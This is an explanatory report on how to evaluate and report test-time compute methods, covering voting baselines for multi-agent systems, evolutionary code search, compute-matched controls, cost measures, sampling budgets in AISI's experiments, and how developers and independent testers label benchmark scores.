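Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, used a vote over five samples as the baseline for six programs that automatically design multi-agent systems. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vote was usually more accurate and often cost less than a tenth as much. The clearest exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which some of the systems produced substantial gains with those two models.

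They then built a task that should suit several agents. Given share prices for many companies, the systems had to work out which of several investors could have reached a profit target first. The automatic systems still did no better than voting. A system designed by experts did better with most of the models. It used separate agents to find the prices and do the calculations for each investor, and ordinary code to compare the results. These findings are stronger evidence against the automatic designs than against dividing up work.

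Comparisons between agent systems are also noisy. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports an 18-point gap between two configurations with one random seed, but the gap did not recur with another seed. In the combined results from both seeds, the largest gap was 7.5 points, with an interval from −1 to 15.

### Evolutionary code search

Some systems evolve programs by asking a language model to modify or combine earlier ones, testing the results, and starting the next round from the better ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improved several mathematical bounds this way. In these problems, a program outputs a candidate, such as an arrangement of circles in a square, and a short check computes how good it is. Best-of-N can use the same check to return the best program in the pool without an answer key.

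*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of this kind, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Independent sampling generates many programs from the same prompt and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

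| Method compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The paper reports that the simple methods matched or exceeded ShinkaEvolve on four and six of the nine problems. Independent sampling lost more often than it won, but some of the losses were tiny. For example, it packed 26 circles into a square with a total radius of 2.632, against ShinkaEvolve's 2.636. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem because they could test many programs at once, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a second run might have changed some of the results.

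The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice on where to place the circles. It reached its best published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If only one method in a comparison receives expert advice, the difference in scores therefore reflects the advice as well as the search.

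How people formulated the problem also affected the results. On one problem, where a lower score is better, all three methods reached 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider range of solutions, all three reached 0.3482.

Results on other tasks were mixed. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, but independent sampling did so in only two. Seeing earlier attempts seems to help when a task requires repeated debugging and improvement.

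Gideoni and colleagues also used AIME questions to test programs that search for the best way to combine several model calls. The search picked the designs that scored highest on the 2024 questions, but their scores fell by more than 10 points on the 2025 questions. Simple votes over five or ten answers fell by only about 5 points and did better on the 2025 questions than any of the designs. The search had picked its designs partly because they got lucky on the 2024 questions. Choosing again with more repeated tests found a design about as good as the ten-answer vote. The compute used for such a search should count toward the method's budget, at least when a user must repeat the search for each new task.

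### Controls that separate the sources of a gain

A method can improve on one sample by writing better samples, choosing better among them, or simply using more compute. Comparisons with different baselines can separate these effects. In a made-up example, a new method writes eight answers from different plans, and a trained judge picks one. The method scores 70% and uses as much compute as ten ordinary samples.

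| Baseline | Score | What the gap from 70% measures |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 50% | The combined effect of plans, judge and extra compute |
| Random choice from the method's own eight answers | 55% | What the judge adds |
| The same judge choosing from eight ordinary samples | 68% | What the plans add |
| Vote over ten ordinary samples | 66% | Whether the method beats a simple use of the same budget |
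| One longer attempt with the same budget | 71% | Whether the task needs several samples at all |

The method scores 20 points higher than a single sample, but its plans add only 2 points when the judge is the same. The judge adds 15 points to the method's own answers. A single longer attempt would have scored slightly higher than the whole system.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses the same-selector control. Each method, including independent sampling from the unchanged model, submits eight programs to the same verifier. If only the new method had access to the verifier, its score would combine the method's benefit with the verifier's.

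Voting isn't always a strong baseline. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes web agents that choose each action by voting among sampled candidates. On one benchmark, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate per step to 43.2% with ten. On another, it fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. A new method that beat the 20-candidate vote on the second benchmark could still do worse than a single candidate. Researchers should therefore compare a method with the best simple baseline that uses no more compute, and choose that baseline on separate questions so that luck doesn't inflate its score.

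Voting needs a substitute when the outputs are free text. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compares its method with the first sample, the longest sample, and universal self-consistency, which asks the model to pick the most typical response. Choosing the longest response is a useful control because judges often prefer longer text. For multi-agent systems, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a baseline in which one final call reads several independent samples and selects or combines them.

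#### Testing whether the messages matter

To show that agents help each other, an experiment also needs a control that replaces their messages with irrelevant ones. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate among ten copies of a small model with two alternatives. In one, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others' answers. In the other, each copy read solutions to unrelated problems. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, and its accuracy was equal or lower.

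The PACE experiment shows why irrelevant messages are a useful comparison. Five agents each received different clues to a question with four possible answers, and the clues they all shared pointed to a wrong one. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 independent answers that used nearly the same amount of compute. Agents that received messages about other questions scored 24.8%, about what random guessing would score, so debate's lead over the vote is not strong evidence for sharing information. Debate did better mainly because the vote kept returning the wrong answer that the shared clues pointed to. One call to the model with all the clues scored 92.5% and used a thirtieth of the tokens, so splitting the clues was the main cause of the failures.

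### Tokens, calls, money and time

The number of samples a baseline needs to match a method's resource use depends on how that use is measured. Suppose a multi-agent system makes nine calls, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 3,000 in total, while an ordinary sample reads 200 tokens and writes 500.

| Measure of cost | Size of the matching vote |
|---|---|
| Tokens written | 6 samples |
| Computing time, if writing takes 12.5 times as long as reading | 7 samples |
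| Model calls | 9 samples |
| Price, if written tokens cost twice as much as read ones | 13 samples |
| All tokens read and written | 19 samples |

A system could beat a vote over six samples and lose to a vote over 19, so its developers could report either result. Mirzaei counted only the tokens a model generated, which favours methods in which the model rereads its own output. For best-of-8, when Mirzaei also counted the tokens the model read, the 3-billion-parameter model's deficit on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 points to 16.8.

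Price also depends on which model does each part of the work. Wang, Jain and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts on 100 Game of 24 problems, using GPT-4 to propose steps. The method solved 76% of the problems for about $160 when GPT-4 also judged the steps, and 72% for about $34 when the cheaper GPT-3.5 judged them. The two systems could make similar numbers of calls, so comparing them by calls would miss most of the difference in cost.

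Comparing methods by waiting time can give yet another result, because independent samples can run at the same time. In *StarOR* (2026), a paper on turning written problems into optimisation programs, going from 2 samples to 32 raised accuracy from 12.5% to 24.9%. The number of generated tokens rose about 16-fold, but the time per problem rose less than threefold, from 37 to 104 seconds. Self-Refine can't save time this way, because each critique has to wait for the previous draft. A single long attempt can't either, so it may use as many tokens as a vote but take several times as long, if there is enough hardware to run the vote's samples in parallel.

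Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for cases where resource use can't be matched exactly. To claim a gain, a method must beat a baseline that had at least as much of every resource named in the claim. To show that a method has no advantage over simple sampling, one only needs a baseline that scored at least as well while using no more of any of those resources.

For a debate, the first round provides one such baseline. The agents answer independently in that round, so researchers can take a vote on those answers and compare it with the final result. The vote uses fewer tokens and calls, and less money and time, than the full debate, so the verdict doesn't depend on which of these measures researchers choose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this test to results that Choi, Zhu and Li published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer averaged 67.0%, a vote over the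 five first-round answers 74.7%, and the full debate 71.5%. The debate therefore beat a single answer by 4.5 points but scored 3.2 points below the vote.

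## How should scores be reported when they depend on the sampling budget?

An AI agent works on a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results. It can use its tokens serially, on one long attempt in which it may find and fix its own mistakes, or in parallel, on several shorter attempts that each start afresh. Which is better depends on the task. If a programming job takes at least 3 million tokens and the budget is 10 million, ten attempts of 1 million tokens will all fail, while one long attempt may succeed. If the task is a short question that each attempt answers correctly 30% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one right answer 97% of the time.

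A benchmark's rules often decide which of these an agent may do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) lists the rules behind many published scores. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, sets a time limit for each task and specifies five attempts with one submission each. A leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard software issues, stops an agent after 50 to 250 turns.

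### The AI Security Institute's experiments

McFadyen and most of the other researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In their main experiment, published in June 2026, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Results from earlier cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

Each model made five attempts per task under each of two feedback conditions. An attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, far more than most published evaluations allow. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read, a summary replaced the older part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended early if the model kept repeating the same one.

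#### One long attempt or ten short ones

The researchers then used these records to compare one attempt with the whole budget to ten attempts with a tenth of it each. The scores below are averages over the six models, and the last column gives the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts | Ten attempts overtake at |
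|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

Parallel attempts helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where the model has no files or programs to work with and shortening an attempt does little harm. They helped least on software issues and research-level mathematics, where an attempt has to build on its earlier work. The FrontierMath gain is very uncertain because it amounts to about a third of one problem on a test of only 12.

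Part of the HealthBench gain is probably noise. A language model graded the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger judges by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Such errors raise the best of ten scores even if they go in both directions about equally often. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out for that reason, but this applies only to averages. The pass mark was 0.38, so an answer that deserves 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the grader's errors clustered on particular questions.

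The gain on Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem. In a check against the same two judges, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

Newer models generally gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

#### Telling the model when it is right

In one feedback condition, the model received the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer. In the other, it was told whether each answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the attempt. On HealthBench, it was instead told how many points it had earned. The table shows how much the score rose between the first submission and the last useful one.

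| Benchmark | No feedback | Told whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

Telling a model whether its answer is right gives it oracle information, because the feedback comes from the answer key. On an exam question, the model can rule out wrong answers one by one until it reaches the right one. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback more realistic for tasks where users can check answers themselves, for example by running code, than for open-ended expert questions.

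The scores without feedback also depend on the answer key. The model didn't know which of its answers was right, but the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any answer was correct. In a separate analysis, they counted only the first or the last answer, which is closer to what a user would receive. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they found it. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

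#### Larger budgets and newer models

Raising the budget above the usual published level helped on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
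| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, which are measured from the highest budgets in common use, after most of the improvement on software had already occurred.

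AISI also argues that fixed budgets understate newer models' abilities more than older ones'. Its strongest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where it measures each model's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Estimates of how fast AI is improving can therefore depend on the evaluators' token limit.

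The public benchmarks give less consistent support to the claim that newer models gain faster from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with extra tokens once it had begun to solve tasks, then calculated the rank correlation between that rate and the model's release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model gained faster than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on the short cybersecurity tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each public benchmark included only six models, so even 0.60 is weak evidence.

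Scores rise with budget partly because longer tasks need more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that this is true even for an agent that works efficiently. That is different from spending, say, eight times the compute to double the length of task a model can manage. AISI found that the tokens needed to solve a task grow almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, which suggests that much of the rise on long tasks comes simply from their length. Even then, a small budget gives a misleading score because it stops the agent before it could finish the longest tasks.

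### The case for performance-against-compute curves

In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown drew on results like these to propose that evaluators plot performance against compute instead of reporting a single number. Longer reasoning, better scaffolds and systems of several agents all raise scores when a developer spends more on running a model. Two models with equal scores at a small budget may have very different scores at a large one, which a single number doesn't show.

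The proposal also covers preparedness frameworks, the policies in which AI companies link safeguards to measured levels of dangerous ability. A test with a small budget could place a model below a threshold that the model would cross with a well-funded attacker's budget. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have found no model able to complete it.

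#### Cost

The most obvious objection is the cost of measurement. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Noam Brown's own warning that measuring what a model can do with $1 million of compute might cost billions of dollars per release. For example, 20 attempts at each of 200 problems, at $1 million per attempt, would cost $4 billion.

Most curves take much less compute than this, because one long attempt can supply many points. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. An attempt that succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at smaller budgets and a success at larger ones, so evaluators don't need a separate run for each budget.

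This shortcut has two weaknesses. It gives credit as soon as a correct answer appears, even if no one could have identified that answer without the answer key. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the shortcut also assumes the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. An agent told it has an hour may start with a quick solution, while one told it has a week may plan first.

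When a sampling budget is too large to test, scores can only be extrapolated from runs with smaller budgets. AISI is developing such forecasts, but they will probably be uncertain because coverage is hard to predict at large sample counts.

#### Plateaus

Another objection is that extra compute soon stops helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, plots benchmark scores against tokens used and finds diminishing returns followed by a plateau. Its trend line averages the ten best models in each range of token use, so it compares different models rather than tracking one model as its budget grows.

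AISI's curves do follow individual models, and they confirm the objection for some tasks. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, but on Terminal-Bench they were still rising slowly at 10 million.

Where the curve of score against sampling budget levels off early, METR considers a single score at a reasonable budget sufficient. But evaluators have to measure the curve to know that it levels off, and a plateau for one generation of models may not hold for the next. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off sooner than those of most of the newer ones.

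#### People who buy one answer

Many users send a request once and use the response they get. The most useful figure for them is the single-sample score at the product's normal settings, because they will never pay for the larger budgets on a curve that extends to $100 per question.

METR describes a way to adjust the score for cost. Let $s(x)$ be the chance of a correct answer when a user spends $x$ dollars. In the simplest case, where a correct answer is worth $V$ dollars and a wrong one is worth nothing, the user should choose the spending that maximises

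$$V s(x)-x$$

Suppose a system is correct 60% of the time at \$0.10 per question, 65% at \$1 and 68% at \$10. If a correct answer is worth \$5, the cheapest option is best, with an average net value of \$2.90 per question compared with \$2.25 for the \$1 option. If a correct answer is worth \$1,000, the \$10 option is best. A published curve of accuracy against cost lets users who value correct answers differently find their own best option, so reports should include the curve and mark the normal setting on it.

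For anyone who can't check the outputs, the curve should show the score of the returned answer, not coverage.

### What developers and testers report now

Developers increasingly say how they obtained a score, but not consistently. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including model announcements, papers and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 69%, no time limit in 77% and no number of attempts per task in 56%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, Anthropic reported 5 to 15 attempts per task for Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI reported no number in its announcement of GPT-5.4.

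A report should state both the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. The same survey lists eight attempts per question for Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam. Those eight attempts could produce an average, a vote or a coverage score.

#### Labels in model announcements

Anthropic usually reports an average of single attempts. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 (the technical report published with the model) sets a default of five trials at the highest effort setting, so the score is an avg@5 estimate of the single-sample score. The later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts multi-agent results in a separate section, which helps readers avoid mistaking them for single-agent scores. The announcement page *Claude Fable 5.2* labels one result, 41.3% on a test of remote freelance work, as a high-effort score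 and refers readers to the system card for the methods.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, but doesn't give the number of attempts beside them. It does report the time per task for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for an earlier model.

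OpenAI paired several scores with relative costs when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This comparison gives only one point on each model's curve of score against cost, so it does not show how either model would score with a larger or smaller budget.

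#### Repeats and intervals from independent testers

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out how this testing company calculates its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations.

| Runs | Evaluations, with number of tasks | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AA-Briefcase (91), AutomationBench-AA (657), AA-Omniscience (3,000), HLE-Diamond (1,000) | 45% |
| 3 | FrontierCode 2.0 (132), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66), Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (70) | 40% |
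| 5 | GDP.pdf (100), CritPt v2 hard subset (40) | 15% |

Artificial Analysis uses most of its repeats on the small evaluations, where lucky samples affect the score most. The exception is AA-Briefcase, which has only 91 tasks and one run but counts for 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis labels four of the nine scores pass@1. It also plots its index against cost per task, and reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

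Cost per task is more informative than price per token. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% and left other prices unchanged. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model cost 20% more per task than Claude Fable 5, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

Some testers also publish intervals. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports single-sample scores on a software benchmark of 65.5% ± 6.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 45.3% ± 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. The lead is far larger than the uncertainty. The next three models scored between 40.8% and 41.5% with similar intervals, so their order is unreliable.

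#### Two scores that are not comparable

R&D World (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 0.9-point lead doesn't show which model is better at these tasks.

The Claude score partly reflects output from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter stops Fable 5. Digital Applied reports that this happened in 20.9% of the trials. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer filters, scored 88.0%. The GPT-5.5 score comes from OpenAI's launch materials and a different setup, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool. Anthropic took its competitors' figures from their published reports rather than running those models itself, so the two scores don't come from a common test.

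Independent testing doesn't remove every such difference. On the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 91.4%, while Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave it 85.0%. Both testers allowed other Claude models to take over when a filter intervened. If those tasks count as failures, Vals AI's score falls to 79.0%. A product's users might prefer the 85.0% because they would also get the replacement model's help, but a researcher studying Fable 5.1 itself would not prefer that score.

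A developer can help by running its own setup alongside a public one. Tabbit describes such a check for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which uses three trials per task, and 29.0% in Anthropic's own setup. Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4% on the leaderboard and 24.7% in Anthropic's setup. Tabbit concludes that the setup can materially change a score. But Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for scores on this benchmark, so both differences between setups could easily be chance.

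### A model results table

The following table shows one way to report results for two models, A and B, using made-up numbers. Each model draws 16 samples on each of 200 tasks. A judge model chooses one output from 4 or 16 samples, and the cost includes \$0.02 for each output the judge reads. The table gives 95% intervals for performance on similar tasks.

| Model | Samples per task, k | Single-sample average | Score selected by the judge | Coverage | All-k reliability | Cost per task |
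|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 56.0% ± 5.7 | – | – | – | \$0.10 |
| A | 4 | – | 64% | 72% | 42% | \$0.48 |
| A | 16 | – | 67% | 78% | 40% | \$1.92 |
| B | 1 | 67.5% ± 6.3 | – | – | – | \$0.80 |
| B | 4 | – | 68% | 70% | 65% | \$3.28 |
| B | 16 | – | 69% | 70% | 65% | \$13.12 |

A note below such a table should give the temperature, effort setting, token and time limits, scaffold and grader. It should also specify whether the model received feedback from the grader and how tasks that another model finished count toward the score. The selected scores need intervals too, as does any difference the developer presents as a gain.

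Different readers would choose different rows. Someone who wants one answer and can't check it should take a single sample from B, which is about as accurate as the judge's choice from 16 samples of A and costs less than half as much. A programmer with a reliable test suite doesn't need the judge and could draw four samples from A for \$0.40, with a 72% chance that at least one passes. A company that needs the same task to succeed every time should choose B, because B completes 65% of the tasks on all four attempts and A completes only 42%.
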